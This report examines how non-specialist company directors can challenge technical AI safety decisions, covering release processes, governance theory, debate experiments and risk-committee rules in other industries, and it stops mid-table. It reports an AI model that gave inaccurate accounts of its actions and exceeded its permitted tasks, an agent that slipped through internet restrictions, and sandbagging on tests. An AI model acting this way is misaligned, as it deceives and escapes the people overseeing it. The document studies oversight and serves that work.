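# How non-specialist directors challenge technical AI risk decisions

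## What boards decide about AI risk, and what most directors cannot judge alone

A company's board of directors is the small group legally accountable for the company's conduct. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest commitments and oversees the rest. Managers run the company from day to day, and some may also sit on the board as executive directors. Independent directors are not executives and have no material tie to the company or its managers. Checking management is mostly their job, because executives who question a plan in the boardroom are often questioning their own work or their boss's.

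At companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, the board also oversees decisions about whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. Most directors are non-specialists, meaning they lack the technical training to judge the evidence for such a decision alone. One exception is Paul Christiano, who had evaluated frontier models for the US government before the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board oversees safety at OpenAI, appointed him to its board and its safety committee. A non-specialist director can still attempt technical challenge, which means questioning the evidence or reasoning behind a technical risk decision in a way that could change the decision.

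Directors depend on managers for nearly everything they know about the company. Independent directors work part-time, and before each meeting they read papers that managers wrote, for an agenda that the chief executive usually helped to set. The staff who could contradict those papers also work for the chief executive. A board can therefore hold the right to decide while the people who prepare its papers control the outcome. Economists call this the difference between formal and real authority. It can happen without bad faith, because an engineer who believes that a model is safe will write a paper in which it looks safe.

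### One release decision, from the tests to the boardroom

OpenAI planned to launch a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved the launch after internal tests raised safety concerns. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, in some tests giving an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Rai does not mention the board playing any part in the decision.

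This kind of case is easy for a director because managers found the problem and stopped by themselves. It is hard when the results look clean and managers want to launch, but someone on the board has a doubt. The steps are much the same in both cases, so it helps to go through them with the hard one in mind.

Staff begin by testing the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for unsafe behaviour such as deception. They cannot test most of these dangers directly. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff run automated tests whose scores stand in for the real danger, and add evidence such as "red-teaming", in which human experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. When a test finds no danger, a director needs to know whether it was strong enough to reveal the danger if it existed.

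Whether a model succeeds at a test depends heavily on how hard the testers tried. Suppose a model can write working code to break into a certain system on one attempt in twenty. Staff who let it try once will see it fail 95% of the time, while staff who let it try fifty times will see at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Both teams could report their results truthfully, and a director who saw only the words "did not succeed" could not tell which team had written them. In the public log of its policy changes, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its tests up to October 2024 had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of many attempts and prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. OpenAI now treats a one-time measurement of ability as a lower bound.

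More attempts would not fix every weakness in a test. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic researchers argued that single-prompt tests may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model might also hide an ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. A non-specialist can still ask how many attempts the team made, with what tools, and whether it tried the same test on a model already known to have the ability, but judging the answers is harder.

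Staff then compare the results with the company's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines such a framework as a corporate policy that outlines how a company manages risk and justifies why those practices keep the risk acceptable. It typically sets thresholds of ability and the safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches them. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is mostly a matter of judgment. OpenAI describes it as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

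So at this step a director can ask who made the judgement and what result would have changed it. That is easy to ask, but it is hard to press managers on the answer because the frameworks are vague. When Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies, every one got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. A director can object to such words but has no agreed limit to hold managers to.

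Next comes a written report. At Anthropic, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a "Risk Report" and other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The most demanding form such a document can take is a safety case, which sets out step by step, with evidence for each step, why the risk from a system is low enough to accept. Stelling and colleagues list the arguments that safety cases for frontier AI usually rely on:

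- *Inability*: the model lacks the dangerous ability.
- *Control*: safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it.
- *Alignment*: the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

A director would want to know whether a safety case relies mainly on a claim of inability, control or alignment, since each can fail in a different way. Weak testing undermines a claim of inability, while a claim of control can fail because someone finds a way round the safeguards. A claim of alignment is undermined if the model behaves well only when it detects a test. Examining this argument is probably a non-specialist's best opportunity to challenge the decision, because a director can ask which premise has the least support without being able to run the tests. Full safety cases are still rare, though. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north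 star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

Finally, the executives decide, and the board is informed or has a say. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for release. They then send the board their decision, the report and the staff's criticisms. The board must give its approval only when the case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger competitors' models already pose. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. At other companies, Stelling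 and colleagues found that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

A director who waits until the tests are over and the launch has a date is late. By then the model may already be in use inside the company, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage before public release. It is better to step in before the tests, when a director can ask what result would stop the launch and managers do not yet know which answer would suit them. Directors could step in even earlier, when training runs are approved. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, noted that OpenAI's new guidelines leave that approval to the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and suggested adding the board.

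### Three arrangements for directors who are not specialists

Boards in older hazardous industries faced a version of this problem long before AI companies did. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It proposes that every AI risk should have a named owner, that the board should oversee senior managers' risk decisions, and that an audit function shielded from peer pressure should be able to challenge them. The following arrangements address how a board can do its part when most of its members cannot interpret the evidence.

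A risk committee, which some companies call a safety committee, is a small group of directors whom the board assigns to oversee risk. Its main advantage is time. Four people who return to the same subject every month can learn its vocabulary and remember what managers told them last time, which is harder for a full board that also has an acquisition and a budget to approve. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its Safety and Security Committee and its board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model, and that the committee would receive regular technical reports and meet safety staff. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee can delay a release, but the campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) doubt that this power is real. A committee of non-specialists still depends on managers for what it knows, unless it has other sources.

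An independent expert adviser is a specialist or panel outside the management chain whose findings go to the board. Outside experts are now fairly common at AI companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI systems, would evaluate the company's models and safeguards from inside the company. Whether such experts help directors depends on who reads their findings, and when. Under its governance framework, OpenAI "may" obtain independent opinions to assist its internal advisory group, but that is advice to management. Anthropic plans to send a Risk Report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and to ask for their comments within 30 days, so directors may have to form a view before those comments arrive. The company intends to work towards having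 the outside review finished before the board's.

Information rights entitle directors to receive, demand or inspect company information, or to question staff directly. If directors can only receive reports, managers choose the contents. A right to demand documents is stronger, but directors must know that a document exists to ask for it, and a non-specialist may not know that there should have been a second test. Talking to the people who ran the tests partly solves this problem, because they can volunteer information that nobody thought to request. Anthropic has a channel of roughly this type for breaches of its policy. The board gets quarterly updates on staff complaints, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member.

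### What it takes to change a decision

Leverage, as the word applies here, is the power to change a decision that management would otherwise have made. Sitting on a committee is not leverage, and neither is asking searching questions if the launch goes ahead unaltered. For a non-specialist director to have it, four conditions have to hold:

1. **Timing.** The director learns of the issue while the decision is still open.
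2. **Discernment.** The director can tell a weak case from a strong one.
3. **Independence.** The director can get a view that management does not control.
4. **Stopping power.** The director, usually together with colleagues, can halt or delay the decision.

None of these conditions makes up for the lack of another. Directors with a veto but no discernment will either approve whatever reaches them or block things more or less at random, and after an expensive mistake or two they will probably start approving everything. An excellent outside report can't affect the decision to launch if it arrives after the launch. The conditions also have different sources. A committee that meets often helps with timing, and an adviser helps with discernment and independence, but stopping power has to come from the company's rules or from the board's ability to replace the chief executive.

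A board's influence is hard to observe. Managers who expect hard questions may drop a weak proposal before any director sees it, so the board can change the outcome without the minutes showing it. A board that never overrules managers might therefore have a lot of influence or none. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is consistent with both, since the executives might have stopped whoever sat on the board, or they might have been considering how the committee would react. The most useful evidence comes from cases where managers and directors disagreed and someone recorded what happened next.

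### Little accident history, and another decision next month

Older industries are an imperfect guide to AI for two reasons. The first is that AI has had few accidents to learn from. In aviation, the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in about 114,155 years of continuous flight. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power trace how a fault could spread and work backwards from possible failures to their causes, and they can check parts of that analysis against decades of incidents. In those industries, a director with no engineering background can at least ask why this year's estimate differs from the record.

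Directors have hardly any past record to go on for the gravest AI risks. Stelling and colleagues point out that safety practice in other fields developed gradually in response to accidents. They argue that AI companies may be unable to rely on this process because some harms could be irreversible or global, abilities may improve faster than safeguards, and competition rewards speed. There are near misses to learn from. Shortly before the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an AI agent slipped through a gap in the company's internet restrictions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Such incidents are worth a director's attention, but they involved existing models, and the board has to decide about the next one.

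AI decisions also come faster. A board that approves a mine or a reactor is deciding about something that will operate for decades. OpenAI, by contrast, previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026 (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*). GPT-6 Astra followed in September, with two more GPT-6 models later that month, and GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A board that met quarterly would have missed most of these decisions while they were open. The safety rules for judging models also change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its safety framework into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and in August OpenAI was rewriting its own after a model came near a critical threshold for cyberattack ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

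Speed does have one advantage for directors who can't evaluate a technical argument directly. They don't have to wait thirty years to learn whether managers judged well. A director who kept the June safety report can compare it in September with what the model did.

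## Theory and experiments on checking people who know more

Comparing an old safety report with later events helps a director learn whom to trust, but the board has to vote on the next launch before it has learned much. Economists and philosophers have worked out what someone in that position can reasonably do, and psychologists and AI researchers have tested parts of the answer on people. Most of the theory begins with two parties, one with the right to decide and the other with more knowledge.

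### Why an uninformed board approves

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives a board and its managers as one example of such a pair. In its model, there are several possible projects, which all look alike to anyone who has not studied them. Each would bring the board some profit and the managers some private benefit, such as an easier job or a better career. At least one is so bad that neither side wants to choose at random. The board and the managers investigate separately, and each side learns either everything about the projects or nothing.

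A board that has learned everything picks its own favourite, whatever the managers propose. If it has learned nothing, it can refuse and get zero, choose blindly and risk the disaster, or accept the proposal. Accepting is best if the managers' favourite is, on average, worth more than zero to the board.

Suppose that the board's favourite project is worth 100 to it and the managers' favourite is worth 60 to it on average. The board becomes informed 20% of the time and the managers 90% of the time. The board chooses in the 20% of cases where it is informed. The managers' proposal goes through when only they are informed, which is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, and nothing happens in the other 8%. The board can expect 0.2 × 100 + 0.72 × 60 = 63.2, less the cost of its own inquiries. It keeps all its formal authority, but the managers have real authority almost three-quarters of the time without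 deceiving anyone.

The same figures show why boards that trust their managers learn little. An uninformed board already expects 0.9 × 60 = 54, so it would gain 46 by becoming informed. If the managers' preferred option were worth 90 to the board, it would already expect 0.9 × 90 = 81 and would gain only 19. Subordinates also gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded or decisions are urgent. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved and then have to rubber-stamp the annual report. A board that faces a new AI model every few weeks is both overloaded and short of time.

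All this assumes that the proposal is worth more to the board, on average, than doing nothing. That may be false for a frontier AI model, because a small chance of enormous harm can outweigh the expected gain. Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar case in a footnote, which is probably the most useful passage in the article for a director. If one of the projects that managers might propose would cause a loss, an uninformed board can withhold approval until the managers show that they are proposing a different one, so directors don't have to find the danger themselves.

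But this works only with "hard" information, which the board can verify once it receives it. The "holistic judgment" OpenAI uses to decide whether a model has reached a threshold is soft, because a director can only choose whether to believe it. The theory also assigns refusal a value of zero, whereas postponing a launch costs an AI company revenue and gives its rivals time, so managers can always reply that waiting is a loss too.

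### Why a stricter board may hear less

A board could respond by checking more, but then managers might tell it less. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) note that a board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but he also gives the board information it can use to interfere.

The 2005 working paper by Adams and Ferreira gives the exact condition. The chief executive knows which set of projects is relevant, and unless he tells the directors, their own research is useless. Let *V* be the value to him of the better advice, *s* the uncertainty that remains after he has heard it, *b* the value he places on keeping control, and *I* the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the board raises the chance that it takes over the decision by *I* × *s*. He therefore tells it only if

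*V* ≥ *I* × *s* × (*b* − *s*).

The brackets include *s* because an informed board that takes over chooses without the remaining uncertainty, which the chief executive likes. If he values control enough, the right-hand side grows with the board's independence until it exceeds *V*. Up to that point he tells the board what he knows, and beyond it he tells it nothing. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board. Adams and Ferreira show that when the chief executive's information advantage is very large, shareholders would never choose a board so strict that he stays silent. This result is uncomfortable for AI companies, where that advantage is about as large as it can be.

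Non-specialist directors have little technical advice to offer, so *V* is small, and the chief executive may tell even a mildly independent board nothing about technical matters. Adams and Ferreira argue that punishing the chief executive for silence may not work, because directors may not know what information they need, and punishment stops being worthwhile if the chief executive often has nothing to report.

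The theory assumes that the chief executive is the board's only source of the information. That assumption fails if a safety engineer can write to a director or an outside reviewer has access to the tests. Anthropic's rule that the Risk Report and the staff's criticisms go to the board also leaves the chief executive less discretion over what to disclose, although managers still control the emphasis. Adams and Ferreira find that the conflict disappears if one body advises and another monitors, as on the two-tier boards of some European countries. They suggest that an audit committee partly separates these roles. A similar question is when a bank needs a separate risk committee.

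### When opposed interests bring out the truth

Directors who can't rely on one source might let interested parties compete to inform them. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), asked when such competition is enough. In this kind of theory, the parties can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever they disclose.

Scepticism alone can prompt disclosure under those rules. In the earlier example, a report states that an AI model "did not succeed" in breaking into a system but omits the number of attempts. If a sceptical director assumes there was only one, staff who made more than one have a reason to disclose the number. The director needs to know that the number of attempts matters and which way managers would want to slant the report, but doesn't need to understand the test.

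Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests reduces or even removes the listener's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. In other settings, competition and scepticism are enough only when combined. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth is, at least one of the people reporting must want it known.

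Competition between informed managers can fail in a boardroom. Managers want the board to know when an AI model is safe, but when it is dangerous, the person most likely to want the board to know is the head of safety, whose budget and job depend on the chief executive. Two executives who argue about a product's price but both want to launch it don't count as opposed. The assumption that managers won't lie is also too generous, since they can shade a judgment in ways that no director could verify. A board that wants competition therefore has to arrange it by giving someone outside the management chain the task of finding fault and the evidence to do it.

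### Whom a novice should believe

If a board uses an outside reviewer who disagrees with management, the directors have two experts and no way to settle the technical question themselves. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can have good reason to believe one expert over another, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts' competence, their interests, and their track records.

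A non-specialist director can't judge most premises of a technical argument, because they are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that only a specialist can tell whether they are true. The director can still watch how each side responds to the other. If the reviewer answers every point that managers make, while the managers leave several of the reviewer's points unanswered, this is some evidence that the reviewer knows more. Executives who regularly present to boards have had a lot of practice at it, and Goldman warns against reading much into speed and polish because people can acquire both by practice.

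Experts' and managers' interests are easier to judge. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Directors don't need technical training to see that managers want a launch, or that a reviewer may want another contract. A bias that everyone in a field shares is much harder for an outsider to notice.

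Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can predict an eclipse, for example, but anyone in the right place can see whether it happens. Some philosophers object that applying tests like these takes some of the expertise the novice lacks. This seems a strong objection to having novices judge arguments, but a rather weak one to having them ask who pays the reviewer.

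Goldman argues that the number of experts who agree matters only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently, and a calculation shows how much difference this independence makes.

### What a second opinion adds

Suppose that one AI model in ten is unsafe. Managers call a model safe in 95% of the cases where it is safe and in 70% of the cases where it isn't. An independent reviewer also calls 95% of the safe models safe, but only 20% of the unsafe ones. These rates are invented, and no board knows the real ones. With 4,000 models, the numbers come out whole:

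| What the board has heard | Safe models | Unsafe models | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3,600 | 400 | 400 / 4,000 = 10% |
| Managers: "safe" | 3,420 | 280 | 280 / 3,700 = 7.6% |
| Managers: "safe"; reviewer: "safe" | 3,249 | 56 | 56 / 3,305 = 1.7% |
| Managers: "safe"; reviewer: "unsafe" | 171 | 224 | 224 / 395 = 57% |

Management's approval hardly changes the odds that a model is unsafe, because managers would have approved most of the unsafe models as well. The reviewer's opinion changes them much more. Each opinion multiplies the odds by the chance of hearing it about an unsafe model divided by the chance of hearing it about a safe one. Management's "safe" multiplies them by 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. The reviewer's "safe" multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and the reviewer's "unsafe" by 0.80 / 0.05, or 16.

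The last two rows of the table assume that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to management's, given whether the model is safe. If the reviewer just repeats management's verdict, the reviewer agrees about all 3,700 models, 280 of which are unsafe, so the chance of danger stays at 7.6%. Goldman proves that a reviewer also adds nothing if they are equally likely to agree with management whether or not the model is safe, for example 80% of the time in both cases.

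In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes the general principle and argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. There seem to be exceptions to the principle. If someone compared several experts before deciding whom to follow, their choice gives you some information about the expert they chose. This probably doesn't help a board much, though, because a reviewer who relies on management's data didn't pick management from several candidates.

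Real reviewers will often be only partly independent. If a reviewer judges independently half the time and otherwise repeats management's verdict, the reviewer's agreement leaves a 4.8% chance of danger, compared with 1.7% for a fully independent reviewer. An objection still means a 57% chance of danger, but the reviewer catches only 112 of the 280 unsafe models that management approved, instead of 224. A board could easily miss this because the objections it receives are as reliable as before.

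Whether this gives directors leverage depends on how much risk they would accept. A board willing to launch at any risk under 20% would go ahead on management's word, so the reviewer could change its decision only by objecting. A board with a 3% limit would launch only if the reviewer agreed with management. A board willing to launch at 57% has no use for a reviewer, because it would launch even if the reviewer objected.

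Objecting also has a downside. The reviewer objects to 395 of the 3,700 models that managers call safe, or about one in nine, and 43% of those objections are wrong.

In the same example, a simple track record can mislead. Someone who called every model safe without looking would be right 90% of the time. The managers are right 88.5% of the time and the reviewer 93.5%, so all three look competent on a count of correct answers. But the managers catch only 30% of the unsafe models, while the reviewer catches 80%. Even with a launch every month, the board would see roughly one unsafe model a year and would have to find out afterwards that it was unsafe, so feedback on rare dangers is slow.

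### Doubts that one member keeps

The calculation also depends on directors hearing the doubt and using it. Groups are bad at this. Psychologists study the problem with "hidden profiles", tasks in which the members together have enough information to find the best option, but each member's own information points to a worse one.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and Candidate B has three good points and six bad ones, so A is clearly better. All three judges know all of A's faults and all of B's strengths. Each judge also knows two of A's strengths and two of B's faults that the others don't know. Each therefore sees two good points and three bad ones in A, and three good points and two bad ones in B, so all three would wrongly vote for B. They can correct the mistake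 only by sharing what each of them alone knows, but people tend to bring up and repeat what everyone already knows.

Lu and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 65 studies of hidden profiles, in which group members must pool information they hold separately to find the best option. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of the discussion on shared information, but did not necessarily make better decisions.

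In a boardroom, the information that all directors share is the papers managers sent out. One director may also have heard from an engineer that a test went badly, while another knows that a safeguard is behind schedule. Neither fact alone would stop the launch, and each director might think theirs too small to mention when everyone else seems satisfied. The chair could try to bring out such facts by asking each director, before the discussion, what they know that isn't in the papers.

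Another common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. These groups also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is harder to uncover.

Sincere dissent seems to work better than a devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared the two while keeping the arguments identical. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes the design. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and saw preprogrammed arguments that seemed to come from other people. Two of these people shared the participant's preference for a low award. In some groups, a third argued for a high one. Some participants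 learned that this person believed the argument, and others that the experimenter had asked for it. Participants then listed their thoughts, which the researchers counted and sorted into original thoughts and paraphrases of what others had said. A devil's advocate mostly led people to reinforce their original opinion, while a sincere dissenter led them to think more widely.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the quantity and quality of the solutions that groups produced. They also varied whether members knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and whether that opinion matched the assigned one. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any version of the devil's advocate. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth adds that a lone challenger frees others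 to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong.

These findings are reasonably consistent. An appointed critic is better than free discussion but worse than a sincere dissenter. For a board, this favours recruiting a director who already has doubts about how the company tests its models over rotating the role of critic among directors who have none. However, a sincere dissenter is harder to manage, and harder to replace once the other directors stop listening.

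### One expert or two opposed ones

AI researchers have run the experiments closest to a director's problem, to learn how people could supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One proposal is debate, in which two experts argue for opposite answers before a non-expert judge.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer hard questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story each defended one of two answers and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both debaters and decided when to stop. In the comparison, "consultancy", the judge heard a single expert, whom the researchers had assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time. Most of the 19 participants were student debaters.

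Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one expert, and the debates were about a third shorter. Of the mistakes that judges made after hearing one expert, 52% came from the expert obscuring the relevant evidence. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped too early, after one round or just after changing their minds, so nobody could answer their final reasoning. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A weak opponent can therefore lose despite having a strong case, and a board that hires one may end up more confident in the wrong answer.

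*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI models in place of the human experts. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with one expert and 88% with two opposed experts. The researchers also made the experts more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the most convincing. With other AI models as judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single experts made them less accurate. If the same is true of people, a board that hears from only one expert will judge less accurately the more persuasive that expert is.

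Later results are less encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on controversial factual claims. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, compared with 88% on the story questions that Khan and colleagues used. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single expert made little difference. The paper reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 1.0).

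*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied debates that exploited known biases in human judgment. Of the 297 people who judged those debates, 86 reported high confidence. Across all the debates, judges at the highest confidence levels were right less than half the time. Neither debate experience, as a judge or participant, nor familiarity with the bias being used made judges more accurate. A director's certainty after hearing a good argument is therefore poor evidence that the argument is correct, and a day of training on cognitive bias may not make that certainty more reliable.

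Sudhir and colleagues, cited in *Confirmation bias* (2025), also criticise the comparison itself, because the single expert has no choice about which side to defend. Such an expert is wrong half the time by design, whereas most of what managers tell a board is presumably true. Other researchers have let the single expert choose which answer to defend, which is closer to what managers do. Debate's advantage over an ordinary management presentation may therefore be smaller than the ten points in the early studies. A more consistent finding, supported by both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, is that judges who hear only one expert do worse when that expert argues more skilfully.

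### From the laboratory to the boardroom

In the story experiments, the experts' only advantage was that they had read the text, which any judge could have done in an hour. A director who received every test log from a frontier model would still not know how to interpret most of them, and learning to do so takes years. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four games between overseers and stronger AI systems, in which every method worked less often as the gap in skill grew. Debate did best of the methods tested when the gap was held fixed.

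Debaters in those experiments also had equal access to the evidence, and software confirmed their quotations. An outside reviewer is a much weaker opponent if they see only documents managers selected, or have only a week to study a system the company spent a year building. Expert panels vary a good deal in what they can see, and nothing in the laboratory results suggests that a panel without access would help.

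Experimenters can score a decision because they know the right answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, they told some groups of students that they had enough evidence to solve a murder mystery and others that they did not, because groups may overlook less when they expect a provable solution. Nobody can promise a board that its evidence is sufficient. If the board delays a launch, it may never learn whether the model would have done harm.

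The most serious gap in these debate experiments is that they gave every judge the final say. They measured whether people can tell a good case from a bad one, but they could not measure whether a director who had rightly spotted a bad case would be able to stop the decision. Directors have to persuade their colleagues and then overrule a chief executive whom they will meet again next month, possibly after the company has promised customers a date.

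## Risk and safety committees in hazardous industries: what rules and standards require

A director who spots a weak case for a decision still has to raise the problem with the board, find allies and delay the decision. Regulators and industry bodies in banking, nuclear power, oil and chemicals have set out how boards should organise themselves to make this possible. They rely mostly on a committee of directors chaired by someone from outside management, or on a single director whose job is to raise safety at every meeting.

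The texts differ a lot in legal force. US law requires large banks to have a risk committee. *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012) is voluntary guidance that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drafted with regulators and companies such as Shell and DuPont. "Process safety" means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial sites, as opposed to injuries such as falls and cut fingers. The *Major Hazard Leadership Intervention Tool*, from the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Competent Authorities, is a guide for British inspectors who question the leaders of sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Inspectors choose the questions that suit the site and should not treat them as a checklist.

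The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) wrote guidance for the boards of offshore oil companies after investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed eleven people. It had wanted the offshore regulator to publish such guidance, but the regulator replied that it lacked the legal authority. The CSB then published its own, partly to show that voluntary advice doesn't require legal authority. The newest text is the Institute of Directors' *Standard* on the competence board members need in industries from petrochemicals to biological research. OEUK, the trade body that jointly published it, describes it in a summary, *Standard Business Risk Management Competency for Board Members of High-Hazard Industries*, as a proposed standard meant to help boards challenge risk decisions.

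These texts prescribe what boards should do, but none of them tests whether boards that comply have fewer accidents. Shaw (2024), in *Corporate Governance for Safety*, draws on experience as an inspector at Britain's nuclear regulator and mentions research that the regulator commissioned in 2023. That research concluded that poor governance appears to contribute to poor safety, but that researchers had not yet established how good governance leads to good safety. Shaw thinks that good governance does lead to good safety, which is a reasonable but untested opinion from someone who has watched many boards. Statistical studies are needed to determine whether the bank rule reduced risk.

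### Who sits on the committee, and who leads it

The bank rule is the most specific of these texts. *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (eCFR, the US government's online version of the rule, as of July 2026) requires the parent company of a large bank to have a risk committee with a written charter. The committee can have no other function, so a bank can't add risk to the work of its audit committee. The risk committee must meet at least quarterly and keep full records, including of its decisions. At least one member must have experience managing the risks of large, complex financial firms.

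The committee's chair must be independent. The chair cannot have worked for the company in the past three years, or be an immediate relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time. The chair must also count as independent under securities or stock-exchange rules. Independence matters because a chair usually has a lot of influence over the agenda and over how long an awkward discussion can go on.

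The rule requires an independent chair and a member with risk expertise, but the chair doesn't have to know anything about risk and the expert doesn't have to be independent. A bank could apparently comply with a chair who can't follow a discussion of risk and an expert who worked on the chief executive's staff until last year.

The rule's asset thresholds have changed several times and may change again. The version above applies from $100 billion in assets. A similar one applies from $50 billion, a threshold that still appeared in CustomsMobile's February 2026 copy of the regulations. LegalFix's *Risk committee requirement for publicly traded bank holding companies* gives an earlier version, which applied from $10 billion. In October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced that the Fed would consider raising fixed-dollar thresholds in line with inflation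 and economic growth, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that on December 1 the Fed was still considering a mechanism for this.

British nuclear regulators do not prescribe who should sit on a board, but most nuclear boards have a committee that considers safety. Shaw has found that it works best when every member is an independent non-executive. This excludes the executives, who usually know the plant best. But an executive member would hear every doubt that staff raise with the committee, and the committee can still invite managers in to answer questions and then ask them to leave.

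The OECD, the British regulators and the CSB ask for a named person rather than a board committee. The CSB calls this person a "board champion", who starts a discussion of process safety at every board meeting and leads the board's oversight of it. That oversight includes monthly safety briefings, quarterly reviews, site visits and immediate notice of any incident in progress. A champion is inexpensive and makes it clear who is to blame if the subject never comes up. But the champion has nobody to share the role with, and the subject may disappear from the agenda when that person leaves.

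It is also unclear whether the champion has to come from outside management. The OECD addresses "senior leaders", which includes both chief executives and non-executive directors, so it gives the same advice to the person who wants to keep the plant running and the person who is supposed to check that person's decisions. The COMAH Competent Authorities want a knowledgeable "board member/senior leader", which could be the company's operations director. The CSB complains, but only in a footnote, that some guidance leaves unclear whether "senior leadership" includes independent directors. This is a serious weakness for technical challenge, because an operations director may champion safety very well but will rarely challenge a decision made by operations.

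### How much the directors should know

The texts disagree about whether a board needs one director who understands the technology, basic training for everyone, or both.

| Text | Expected of one person | Expected of the rest |
|---|---|---|
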